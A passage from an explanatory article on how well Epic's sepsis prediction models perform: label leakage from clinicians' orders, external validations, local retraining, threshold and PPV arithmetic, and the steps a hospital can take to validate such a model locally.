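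Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. Epic's approach also has some merit, because clinical criteria have their own problem with timing. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read short accounts of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the most widely used clinical definition. A model could therefore flag a patient several hours before the Sepsis-3 onset and still be late by these clinicians' standards. An onset based on what doctors did is closer to the time when treatment should begin, but only for patients whose doctors noticed the sepsis in time.

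*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the accuracy of a locally trained ESM v2, the revised version of the model, and how far in advance it warned still varied substantially with the definition of sepsis used.

### Inputs that give away a doctor's suspicion

Epic's label put the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician acted, and the model's inputs included clinicians' actions, such as giving antibiotics. Suppose a doctor sees a feverish patient at 2:00, suspects sepsis, and orders a lactate test, blood cultures (which check the blood for bacteria) and antibiotics. When the model next runs, at 2:20, it picks up these orders and the score passes the threshold. At 3:00 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. By the usual way of counting, the model has predicted sepsis 40 minutes ahead, but the doctor has learned nothing, because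 the score rose in response to the doctor's own orders. Researchers call it label leakage when information that depends on the answer gets into a model's inputs.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, set out to measure how much of ESM v1's accuracy came from this. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. For each stay they found when the patient met the criteria and when clinicians first ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test. In 85% of the sepsis cases, the first of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. They then evaluated the model three times, excluding more of the later scores each time.

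| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity at 6 | PPV at 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole stay, even after sepsis began | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

When the whole hospital stay is included, ESM v1 looks more accurate than in Epic's own figures. Before a clinician had ordered anything that suggested sepsis, it ranked patients no better than chance. Jenna Wiens, the study's senior researcher, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) that she suspected the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

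Leakage may not account for the whole fall, since a model that has to score patients earlier also has less data. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record when the earliest of the four orders went in, compared with 79 by the time they met the criteria. The researchers tried to separate the two effects by building a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 at the earlier cut-off, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If the simple model's loss of 0.09 is roughly the effect of having less data, the other 0.06 that Epic's model lost is probably due to its reliance on orders. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that the early hours are difficult for any model and that ESM v1 was worse at them than it needed to be.

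An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing, which seems odd for a model that uses blood pressure and temperature. The reason may be that the evaluation gives each stay its highest score within the period that counts. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of arriving, and most had an order before that, so the model had only a few chances to score them. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours, and many would have had far more scores, which makes a high maximum more likely. This makes the test hard on the model, but it is also realistic, because a false alarm interrupts a nurse as much on day three as on day one.

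The strictest cut-off is also open to question, because a lactate test does not prove that a doctor has recognised sepsis. Of the lactate orders, 38% came from order sets, ready-made bundles that a clinician can sign with a click, and an alert might still have helped a clinician who ordered the test without thinking much about it. When Kamran and colleagues ignored the tests and cut only at orders for antibiotics or fluids, the AUROC was 0.55, which is higher but still too low for a useful sepsis alarm.

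These figures all come from one hospital, but results elsewhere are consistent with them. EHRIntelligence covered a study of about 60,000 admissions to five hospitals in a single health system, where a threshold of 8 gave ESM v1 better balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) than simple checklists that clinicians had used for years. But at thresholds of 8 to 10, clinicians had already acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached the threshold. Raising the threshold, as Epic advises, therefore delays alerts as well as missing more cases. Across 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023, the alert came a median of 0 minutes before sepsis began, so about half of the alerts gave no advance warning.

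Several articles about the Kamran study describe its AUROCs as shares of patients. The university's news release says that the model could correctly identify high-risk patients 87% of the time in one analysis and 62% in another, and that it gave higher scores to only 53% of the patients who got sepsis when it scored them before a blood culture order. HealthITAnalytics wrote that the tool "correctly flagged high-risk patients in 87 percent of cases". But AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. The model's sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it flagged, was 38% on the scores that gave an AUROC of 0.62. A hospital that read 62% as the share of cases caught would expect the alarm to catch about 1.6 times as many cases as it does.

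### The same question for Epic's other models

Patel and colleagues at Northwell Health, a New York health system, also pooled the results in their review wherever a model had more than one outside test, and compared the pooled results with the figures in Epic's own documents. The 22 studies in the review cover more than 2.3 million patients at 34 sites, though some people are counted more than once because many of the entries are hospital stays.

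| Model | Studies | Pooled AUROC | Epic's figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deterioration | 7 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis (ESM v1) | 3 | 0.65 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| End of life | 3 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Every pooled figure is below Epic's, but the gap varies a lot. The deterioration index did about as well as Epic said it would. The readmission model did only slightly worse, and the two confidence intervals just meet after rounding (0.68 to 0.73 for the outside tests, 0.73 to 0.74 for Epic's). Two other models did well in the one outside test each had. The model for death in intensive care reached 0.89, almost the same as Epic's 0.90, and the model that predicts whether an emergency patient will need a bed reached 0.84.

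The deterioration index may have held up partly because its outcome is easier to define. A move to intensive care or a death is recorded with a time, while whether a patient has sepsis depends on the definition used. This can't fully explain the difference, though, because the end-of-life model also predicts death and had one of the largest gaps. For that model, the mix of patients seems to matter more. It scored 0.82 in a general population of 215,731 older adults, but 0.73 and 0.71 in the other two studies, which included only people with cancer. Ranking patients who are all seriously ill is harder than telling them apart from healthy people. The same pattern was more extreme for the readmission model, which scored 0.76 among general patients at one North Carolina hospital and 0.51 among 467 people receiving antibiotics through a drip at home.

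The pooled AUROC of 0.65 for sepsis is less reliable than its 922,754 stays suggest. It combines the three studies described above, one of nine hospitals and two from Michigan that cover some of the same months at the same hospital. Patel and colleagues used Kamran's 0.62, from before the criteria were met, rather than the 0.47, so the pooled figure still includes whatever the model picked up from clinicians' orders. In the review, 99.7% of the variation between the sepsis results is beyond what chance would explain. With samples this large, even small differences would produce a high percentage, so the range across the nine hospitals, 0.54 to 0.72, is a better guide to what a new site might get. Tuttle and colleagues put the full range of published AUROCs for ESM v1 at 0.47 to 0.83, and much of that spread comes from differences in the scores and sepsis definitions that researchers used.

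Patel and colleagues suggest several causes for the shortfall, none of which they consider unique to Epic, including models that fit their development data too closely, different patients, and changes over time. They also warn that hospitals may be less likely to publish poor results, which would make the pooled figures too high. The figures could also be too low, since a bad result for a famous product is newsworthy.

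In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson responded that most of the studies had tested first-generation models, and that the current sepsis model has localisation built in and had been through an independent validation at four health systems. All three sepsis studies did test the first version, ESM v1, and Wong and colleagues found the second version more accurate on every measure they used. But many organisations had not yet moved to the second version by the summer of 2025.

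## Does retraining the model on each hospital's data fix the problem?

Epic began work on ESM v2 in February 2021, four months before the Michigan results came out, and released it to customers in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The company changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis that it learns to predict, and let customers retrain it on their own records. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* cites corporate documents in which Epic recommended that hospitals retrain the model before using it with patients.

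### What Epic changed

ESM v1 was a weighted sum, so a fast heart rate added the same amount to every patient's total. ESM v2 uses gradient-boosted trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions (is the lactate above 2? is the patient over 65?) that ends in a number, and the score comes from adding up these numbers. The training program builds the trees one at a time, usually over many rounds, and each new tree is built to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. Because one question can follow another, a fast heart rate can count for more in a patient whose blood pressure is low. Epic chose the model's 66 inputs from about 900 candidates.

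The new outcome is Sepsis-3, which requires a suspected infection and a failing organ at about the same time. For a suspected infection, Wong and colleagues required that doctors had sent a sample of body fluid for culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics, starting between 72 hours before the culture order and 24 hours after it. The patient's score on SOFA, a scale of organ failure, also had to rise by at least two points between 48 hours before the suspected infection and 24 hours after it. Epic told Becker's that Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the first model. The definition came out in 2016, after the period covered by ESM v1's training data but two years before Epic released the model.

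Sepsis-3 reflects a patient's illness more closely than a billing code does, but it still requires a culture and antibiotics, so a model trained on it cannot learn from cases that nobody suspected.

Localisation keeps Epic's design, inputs and training settings and retrains the model on the site's own records. Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 adult encounters from the first five months of 2023. Local training can change which inputs the trees split on, the cut-offs they use and how much each split result adds to the score. Researchers describe the step as local training, fine-tuning or reweighting the inputs, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of Epic's original model remains.

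A model can be trained on data from a whole hospital system instead of a single hospital. Mass General Brigham trained one model for a system of nine hospitals, including two critical access hospitals (small, mostly rural ones). Those two had only 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months of testing, probably too few to train a model of their own. The shared model's AUROC was 0.89 in the critical access hospitals, 0.88 in the academic centres and 0.90 in the community hospitals.

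### Results at four health systems

Wong and colleagues tested the localised model on 227,091 encounters between August 2023 and March 2025. The encounters came from a large academic hospital in Michigan, another in Oregon, six Emory hospitals around Atlanta, and MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland that treats many patients with little or no insurance. ESM v2 generated the live alerts, while ESM v1 scored the same patients without triggering alerts.

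| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that threshold | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| PPV at that threshold | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
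| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

ESM v1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its PPV from 0.07 to 0.14. ESM v2 was better at every site and every threshold. Unlike ESM v1, it also performed about as well as Epic had reported (0.83 to 0.86 at three test sites).

The study cannot show which of Epic's changes produced the improvement, because every site adopted them all at once and none ran the new model without localisation. The comparison also favoured ESM v2 because the researchers counted cases by the Sepsis-3 definition, which ESM v2, unlike ESM v1, was trained to predict.

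Live alerts could also have inflated the new model's measured performance. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders help the patient qualify as a Sepsis-3 case. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small because sepsis rates did not change after the switch and all four sites had already been using ESM v1 alerts with the same workflow. The silent test at Mass General Brigham supports their view, since the AUROC was still 0.89 even though clinicians never saw the scores.

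The clearest gain is that ESM v2 depends much less than ESM v1 on clinicians having already acted, although medication is still among its inputs. When Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off back to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 at each site. At Michigan it fell from 0.82 to 0.80, whereas ESM v1's had fallen from 0.62 to 0.47 there in the earlier study.

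Mass General Brigham's results are more mixed. Cutting off the scores at the first antibiotic or blood culture order did not lower the AUROC for Sepsis-3, but cutting them off at the first lactate order lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75. The drop may have more to do with the patients than with the model. The lactate cut-off also raised the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the PPV averaged over all levels of sensitivity, from 0.24 to 0.38. This would happen if the cut-off left a smaller, sicker group in which sepsis was more common.

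The 60% sensitivity applies only to the cases left after the exclusions in the last row of the table. It works out to about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, where 69.9% of cases remained, and 54% at Emory. Many of the excluded patients were probably so ill on arrival that nobody needed an alert. But the gap between these figures and 60% depends largely on how quickly a hospital draws and processes blood, which retraining does not affect.

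### Why one threshold cannot suit every site

The differences in PPV follow from some simple arithmetic. Take *N* patients, and let the prevalence be the share of them who have sepsis. The number with sepsis is *N* × prevalence, and the model flags a share of them equal to its sensitivity. The number without sepsis is *N* × (1 − prevalence), and the model wrongly flags a share of them equal to 1 − specificity. PPV is the true flags divided by all flags, and *N* cancels:

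PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

At Michigan, the model correctly flags 0.60 × 0.041 = 0.025 of all patients and falsely flags 0.17 × 0.959 = 0.163. PPV is 0.025 ÷ (0.025 + 0.163) = 0.13, as in the table.

Dividing the true flags by the false ones gives a version that is easier to reason with:

true flags ÷ false flags = (sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)) × (prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence))

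The first bracket is how much a flag multiplies the odds of sepsis, and the second is those odds before the model scores anyone. At Michigan the odds start at about 1 to 23 and a flag multiplies them by 3.5, which gives 6.6 false flags for every true one. At MetroHealth the odds start at 1 to 55, but a flag multiplies them by 15, which gives 3.6 false flags for every true one. MetroHealth therefore has a better PPV, even though sepsis is less than half as common there. With Michigan's specificity, MetroHealth's PPV would be about 6%.

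Raising the threshold lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. If all four sites had used Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan, which needed a threshold of 14 to reach 60%. At the other three sites it would have caught more than 60%, with more false alerts than that target required. No single threshold gives all four sites the same sensitivity, and the workload at a given sensitivity differs widely between sites.

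Even after local training, a score of 30 at Emory need not mean the same as a score of 30 in Oregon, because the score is not a probability and each site's model has its own decision trees. At Mass General Brigham, the average gap between the predicted risk (the score read as a percentage) and the observed rate was about 5 percentage points, in a population where only 2.9% had sepsis. No threshold there gave a PPV above 50%.

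The best threshold can also differ between patient groups within one health system. Researchers at Mass General Brigham looked for the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity. For all patients it was 9, which caught 82% of sepsis cases and flagged 21% of encounters, with a PPV of 11%. For patients admitted from the emergency department it was 18, which caught 69% of cases and flagged 36% of encounters, with a PPV of 20%. A hospital that used 9 for everyone would get many alerts on its wards.

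Repeated alerts add to the burden on staff. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the site, to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. They recommend silencing further alerts for a while after each one. In their simulation, silencing alerts for eight hours greatly reduced their number, but most of the remaining alerts were still false. When Tuttle and colleagues muted alerts for eight hours in their hour-by-hour analysis, however, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They suspect that early false alarms, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, silence the alerts that would have come at the right time.

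### Three definitions, one set of scores

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes how Mass General Brigham ran its localised model silently on 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024 and compared the scores with three definitions of sepsis. Researchers usually use Sepsis-3. US hospitals use SEP-1 to report the quality of their sepsis care to Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. The public health agency uses the Adult Sepsis Event to track how common sepsis is. The last two columns use the best-balanced threshold for each definition.

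| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV | Median warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

Although the model was trained on the Sepsis-3 definition, it ranked patients most accurately under SEP-1. One likely reason is that SEP-1 requires at least two signs of body-wide inflammation, such as fever and a fast heart rate, as well as a failing organ, so patients who meet it tend to look very different from everyone else. PPV is still much lower under SEP-1 than under Sepsis-3 because fewer than half as many patients meet SEP-1. When prevalence is low, halving it nearly halves PPV if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

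A manager who wants better SEP-1 results and an infection specialist who tracks Adult Sepsis Events could judge the same installation differently because they define sepsis differently. Retraining does not resolve this disagreement, since a site has to train on one definition, which here was the vendor's.

### How low-risk patients raise the AUROC

Mass General Brigham's AUROC of 0.89 covers everyone who came to the hospital, and 68% of them were emergency patients who went home without being admitted. The AUROC was 0.75 among the 43,247 patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for about three-quarters of the sepsis cases.

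The gap comes from the way AUROC averages over pairs of patients. Consider a woman with sepsis who is admitted from the emergency department. The hospitals had about 39,000 patients without sepsis whom they admitted the same way, and about 135,000 whom they sent home. The model ranks a patient like her above an admitted patient without sepsis about 75% of the time. Suppose it ranks her above someone who went home 95% of the time, which is an invented figure but a plausible one, since many of those people had minor problems. Her chance of outranking a random patient without sepsis is then

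(39 × 0.75 + 135 × 0.95) ÷ 174 = 0.91

which is close to the overall result. The 135,000 easy comparisons raise the average, although the model is no better at telling apart the patients in hospital beds, about whom the staff are unsure. A hospital with no emergency department could run the same model and measure something nearer 0.75.

The pattern holds when the researchers divide patients by urgency. Among patients whom triage nurses rated most urgent, 18% had sepsis and the AUROC was 0.74. In the "less urgent" category, 0.1% had sepsis and the AUROC was 0.95. The pattern also holds by hospital unit. For sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 for scores from the emergency department, 0.82 for scores from the wards and 0.76 for scores from intensive care.

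Some of the variation between the four health systems probably has the same cause. The median encounter lasted about five hours or less at MetroHealth and Emory, but more than a day in Oregon. MetroHealth and Emory also had the highest AUROCs. Wong and colleagues add that ESM v2 is probably better at finding sepsis present on arrival than sepsis that develops in hospital, which is harder to predict. Even ESM v1 reached an AUROC of 0.84 at one of the four sites, compared with 0.63 at Michigan in 2021. A high AUROC does not guarantee much warning. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, and the median alert came less than two hours before sepsis.

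### How much does localisation itself add?

The best evidence is indirect. Tuttle and colleagues tested the standard version of ESM v2, without localisation, in Boston. Its AUROC of 0.86 falls within the range of the four localised sites. The closest comparison is Mass General Brigham, which tested the model in the same region and year, on patients with a similar rate of sepsis.

| | Sensitivity | AUROC | PPV |
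| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard version (Tuttle and colleagues) | 62% | 0.86 | 14.5% |
| Localised version (Mass General Brigham) | 60% | 0.89 | 20% |

On these figures, localisation would reduce false alerts from about six to four for every true one. This would be a worthwhile gain, but localisation may not account for all of it, since the two studies covered different patients and applied Sepsis-3 slightly differently.

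A comparison that counts every prediction separately seems to show a far bigger gap, 0.62 for the standard version and 0.84 for the localised one. Much of that gap is probably due to method. Tuttle and colleagues calculated an AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them, so each patient was compared only with others at the same point in their stay. Because most sepsis occurs early, pooling predictions from all hours can raise a model's AUROC if it scores new arrivals higher than people who have been in hospital for days. Running the standard and localised versions on the same patients would settle the matter, but neither Mass General Brigham nor the four systems did so.

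Tailoring a vendor's model does not always recover the advertised performance. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes a model that two children's emergency departments adapted to their own workflow. Over 331,061 visits, its accuracy was substantially below the vendor's figures once the researchers accounted for the threshold and the timing of alerts. They attributed the gap to local workflows, charting habits and the mix of patients. Low prevalence also makes the task harder, since only 0.34% of those visits involved sepsis. At that prevalence, a model with the sensitivity and specificity that ESM v2 showed at MetroHealth (0.60 and 0.96) would have a PPV of about 5%.

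### A model that held up without retraining

Sepsis Watch, a neural network built at Duke, is a counterexample. It processes a patient's measurements in sequence, and its developers trained it on Duke patients from 2014 and 2015. In *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested it on visits in 2020 and 2021 to four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio.

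| Emergency department | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | PPV at 60% sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Akron City | 3.8% | 0.919 | 23.9% |
| Barberton | 3.7% | 0.906 | 23.1% |
| Wadsworth | 1.9% | 0.928 | 20.1% |
| Green | 1.0% | 0.960 | 16.3% |

The department with the highest AUROC has the lowest PPV because it has the least sepsis. Green and Wadsworth are standalone emergency departments, and their patients are less ill on average. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was much more stable than ESM v2's, falling between 0.8 and 0.9 on a scale of 0 to 1 at all four departments. However, these departments belong to one health system and may have more similar practices than Michigan and Emory do.

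The study is weak evidence that Duke's model is better than Epic's for other reasons too. Valan and colleagues counted only the first 36 hours after arrival at an emergency department, where ESM v2 also does best. In a separate test on 35,076 emergency visits, cited by Tuttle and colleagues, ESM v2 had an AUROC of 0.90, close to the results in Ohio. The Duke team also tested its own model, using its own definition of sepsis and historical data. However, it applied a stricter standard in one respect. It counted an alert as correct only if sepsis followed within 12 hours, while the per-patient figures from the four health systems and Mass General Brigham had no such limit.

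The Ohio results show that a model can work in another state, five years after its training data ended, with its parameters unchanged. Local retraining is therefore not always necessary, at least for emergency patients. Valan and colleagues point out that retraining also costs money, because a site needs expert staff and computing power.

### Who has switched

Cost may be one reason hospitals have been slow to adopt the new version. In May 2025, by Epic's count, 125 organisations were using ESM v1 and 78 were using ESM v2. By August, 95 were using ESM v2. ESM v2 ranked patients by risk better than ESM v1 at all four sites where the two ran side by side, so most hospitals on ESM v1 would probably get better rankings by switching.

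Hospitals that retrain the model would still have to choose a threshold from their own results, decide which patients to alert on, and find staff to sort true alerts from false ones. A health system that retrains ESM v2 on its own data but keeps the default threshold of 25 could miss more than 40% of the sepsis cases the model can score, as Michigan would have.

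## What should a hospital check before it turns the model on, and how many do?

A hospital can discover a problem like Michigan's only by testing the model on its own patients, which is called local validation. The health systems that have published such tests followed much the same steps. The order matters because an early mistake can invalidate every later measurement.

### Choices to make before looking at any scores

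A hospital should first decide what staff should do in response to an alert. It could send a nurse to repeat the patient's vital signs, prompt a doctor to consider antibiotics, or call a rapid response team to the bedside. Repeating vital signs takes a few minutes, so nurses can put up with a fair number of false alarms, but a rapid response team sent to a false alarm is unavailable to a patient who needs it. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a 2026 review, recommends starting from a specific clinical problem rather than from whichever model is available, advice that is easy to ignore when the vendor's model is already in the record.

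In *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, Ngwu (2026) gives rules for when to hold back a model that reads heart tests, and most of them also apply to sepsis models. Ngwu would delay a launch if nobody is clearly responsible for responding to an alert, or if staff cannot act on it in time. At the three Boston-area hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied, the median alert for a true case came two hours before sepsis began, so a nurse who reviewed flagged patients once a shift would usually be too late.

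The hospital should then choose the definition of sepsis it will use to judge the model, before seeing any results. The same scores at Mass General Brigham gave AUROCs from 0.85 to 0.94 under different definitions, so a hospital that chose afterward could pick the most flattering one. Someone must also write a database query that applies the definition to every patient, and such queries often contain mistakes. The Mass General Brigham team checked theirs against 35 randomly chosen patient records. A check of that size will catch major mistakes but not rare ones. Even if all 35 records agree with the query, the query could still be wrong for up to about 8% of patients.

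The next thing to check is the input mapping. The hospital can take some current patients and compare what the model received for each input with the chart. It makes sense to include patients from every unit and to favour the sickest, since the unmapped oxygen row in the earlier example affected only people on high-flow oxygen in one unit. The hospital can also calculate, for each input, the share of patients on each unit with no value. If no patient in an intensive care unit has a lactate result, there is almost certainly a mapping fault.

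### Running the model silently

Silent running tests the whole path from chart to score on the data the model will receive, with no risk that a bad score changes a patient's treatment.

It also gives a cleaner measurement than the hospital can get later, because alerts affect the outcome once staff see them. An alert may prompt the orders that help a patient qualify as a Sepsis-3 case. It may also lead a doctor to treat an infection early enough to prevent organ failure, which makes a useful alert look like a false alarm.

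Hospitals have also used this method outside the United States and for conditions other than sepsis. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British hospital trust that first ran its X-ray software in "shadow mode", with the output hidden from radiologists. Staff used the results to configure the software and prepare a safety case, the document in which an NHS organisation explains why a system is safe to use.

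There is little agreement on how to run a silent trial well. Mass General Brigham ran ESM v2 silently for five and a half months, and the Boston-area hospitals for 11 weeks. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, silent trials vary widely in their terms and reporting, and no formal guidance exists. A hospital that says it ran a model silently could therefore have done a careful study or only checked the results occasionally for two weeks. *High Time for Pathology AI* adds that silent running can test accuracy, technical reliability and likely failures, but cannot directly show whether a tool reduces workload or changes decisions. Nurses do not see the alerts during a silent trial, so it cannot measure how they respond to them.

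### What to measure

AUROC is the usual starting point, but a model with a good AUROC can still be nearly useless at its working threshold. *External Validation of Epic* (2026) evaluated a different Epic model, which estimates a patient's risk of an opioid use disorder or overdose. Among 704,768 patients at three large health systems, its AUROC was 0.815, higher than ESM v1's in most outside tests. But the model flagged only 185 (8%) of the 2,362 patients who had one of these outcomes within a year. It ranked patients well, but it underestimated the risk of those who had these outcomes, and the threshold was so high that it flagged only 4 patients in every 1,000.

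The AUROC alone would not have revealed this, so the hospital also needs to check calibration. To find out what a sepsis score means locally, it can group patients into score bands and count how many in each band developed sepsis. If one in seven patients scoring between 25 and 35 did, the alert can include that figure for clinicians.

The hospital should then repeat the measurements using only scores from before clinicians acted, because an alert that comes after the doctor's order is of little use. When Wong and colleagues did this, the AUROC hardly changed, but the warning time changed at one site.

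| Median warning for ESM v2 | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Before the clinician's first order | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

In Oregon about two-thirds of the apparent warning time disappears. A hospital considering a launch should use the lower row.

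The result of this check depends on how the chosen definition dates the onset of sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* dates the onset of Sepsis-3 from the culture or the antibiotics. Cutting off the scores at the first culture or antibiotic order made no difference to the AUROC there, probably because the definition had already put the onset at about the same moment. The lactate cut-off was a more informative test, and it lowered the AUROC to 0.75.

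The next check is how the model performs across subgroups, and for this the hospital has to decide what it means by fair. In the Boston data, at a threshold of 25, ESM v2 caught 63% of sepsis cases among White patients and 60% among Black patients, but it falsely flagged 15% of White patients without sepsis and 6% of Black patients without it. The model would therefore pass a test for similar sensitivity but fail one for similar false alarm rates. Age may account for some of the difference, since the model falsely flagged 32% of patients over 69 and fewer than 1% of those under 34.

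None of these comparisons can show whether doctors tend to miss sepsis in a particular group of patients. A case that nobody suspected never meets the Sepsis-3 criteria, so the model's failure to flag it counts as correct.

### Counting patients or counting scores

Published results for the same model can differ several-fold depending on whether researchers count each patient once or every score separately. Suppose the 70-year-old woman from the opening example meets the criteria for sepsis at 4:00. She gets eight scores between 2:00 and 3:45, and the five from 2:45 onwards are above 25. A man with lung disease but no sepsis has a score that stays above 25 for a whole day, which is 96 scores in a row.

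Counting by patient gives one true alarm and one false one, a PPV of 50%, and the model caught the only case of sepsis. Counting by score gives 5 true alarms and 96 false ones, a PPV of 5%, and the model raised an alarm at 5 of the 8 scores that came before sepsis.

The gap in real data is similar. These are the results for ESM v2 at Michigan with a threshold of 14:

| What counts as a correct flag | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV | Flags per correct flag |
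| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient flagged at any time before sepsis | 0.82 | 60% | 13% | 8 |
| Score followed by sepsis within 4 hours | 0.75 | 25% | 2% | 69 |
| Score followed by sepsis within 12 hours | 0.75 | 22% | 3% | 35 |
| Score followed by sepsis later in the stay | 0.72 | 19% | 13% | 8 |

Tuttle and colleagues argue that counting by patient also makes the model look better than it is. In their count by patient, they used only the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, but the entire stay for everyone else. A false alarm on Monday in a patient who developed sepsis on Thursday was therefore not counted. Patients without sepsis also stayed for a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with it, so most patients without sepsis had little time to set off a false alarm.

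The bias can also make a model look worse. In the Michigan study by Kamran and colleagues, the long stays of patients without sepsis counted against the model. Before a hospital compares its own figure with a published one, it should check how many emergency patients who went straight home each figure includes.

Counting by patient shows how many sepsis cases the model would flag at least once, and how many patients staff would have to assess if they assessed each one once. Counting by score is better for telling a nurse how far to trust an alert. To plan staffing, the hospital needs to know how many alerts will appear under the muting rule it plans to use. The silent run supplies all three numbers, because the hospital can apply any threshold and muting rule to the stored scores.

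### Setting the threshold and deciding

Statistical software can pick the threshold that best balances sensitivity and specificity. At Mass General Brigham that threshold was 9, which would have flagged about 42,000 of the 198,494 encounters in the silent run. That is 250 patients a day across nine hospitals, about 29 of whom had sepsis. Whether 250 is a sensible number depends on who will review them, which the statistical calculation doesn't take into account. Ngwu recommends that a threshold be chosen by its consequences for staff and patients "rather than selected for statistical convenience".

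Starting from the available staff time and working back to a threshold is more useful. At the Boston-area hospitals, a threshold of 25 flagged about 4,480 patients in 77 days, or 58 a day, of whom 8 later developed sepsis. If each assessment took ten minutes, the hospitals would need nearly ten hours of staff time every day. If they had only five hours, they would have to raise the threshold and miss more cases, or alert on fewer kinds of patient.

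The work would also fall mostly on the emergency department, because 13.6% of scores reached 25 in the first two hours after arrival, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. A hospital-wide average would understate the workload there.

A hospital can also ask whether the alerts are worth having at all, using a method called decision curve analysis, which the Mass General Brigham team applied. Staff first say how many false alarms they would accept to find one true case. If the answer is nine, each false alarm costs a ninth of what a true one is worth. In the table of 1,000 Boston patients, the model flagged 20 true cases and 120 false ones, so its net benefit is

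20 − 120 ÷ 9 = 6.7

The hospital compares this with having no alert, which scores 0, and with assessing everybody, which scores 33 − 967 ÷ 9 = −74. On those terms the model is worth using. If staff would accept only five false alarms for each true case, the model's net benefit is 20 − 120 ÷ 5 = −4, and the hospital would do better with no alert than with one at that threshold. Because the result depends on how many false alarms staff would accept, the people who will respond to the alerts should choose that number.

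The last step is to decide whether to go ahead. Ngwu recommends a written local evidence report that names the approved patients, the model version, the threshold, the expected workload and the remaining limitations. A hospital would be sensible to write down what would count as failure before the silent run ends, because a team that has spent six months on a model will be reluctant to drop it. ESM v2 performed much better in Mass General Brigham's emergency departments than in its intensive care units, so a hospital with similar results could turn it on only in its emergency departments.

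### The small hospital's problem

All of this assumes enough cases to measure. The two critical access hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system had 102 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months, or about 50 each. Suppose one such hospital tests the model alone and finds that it flagged 30 of its 50 cases, a sensitivity of 60%. The usual 95% interval for a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases is

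*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) = 0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.24 ÷ 50) = 0.60 ± 0.14

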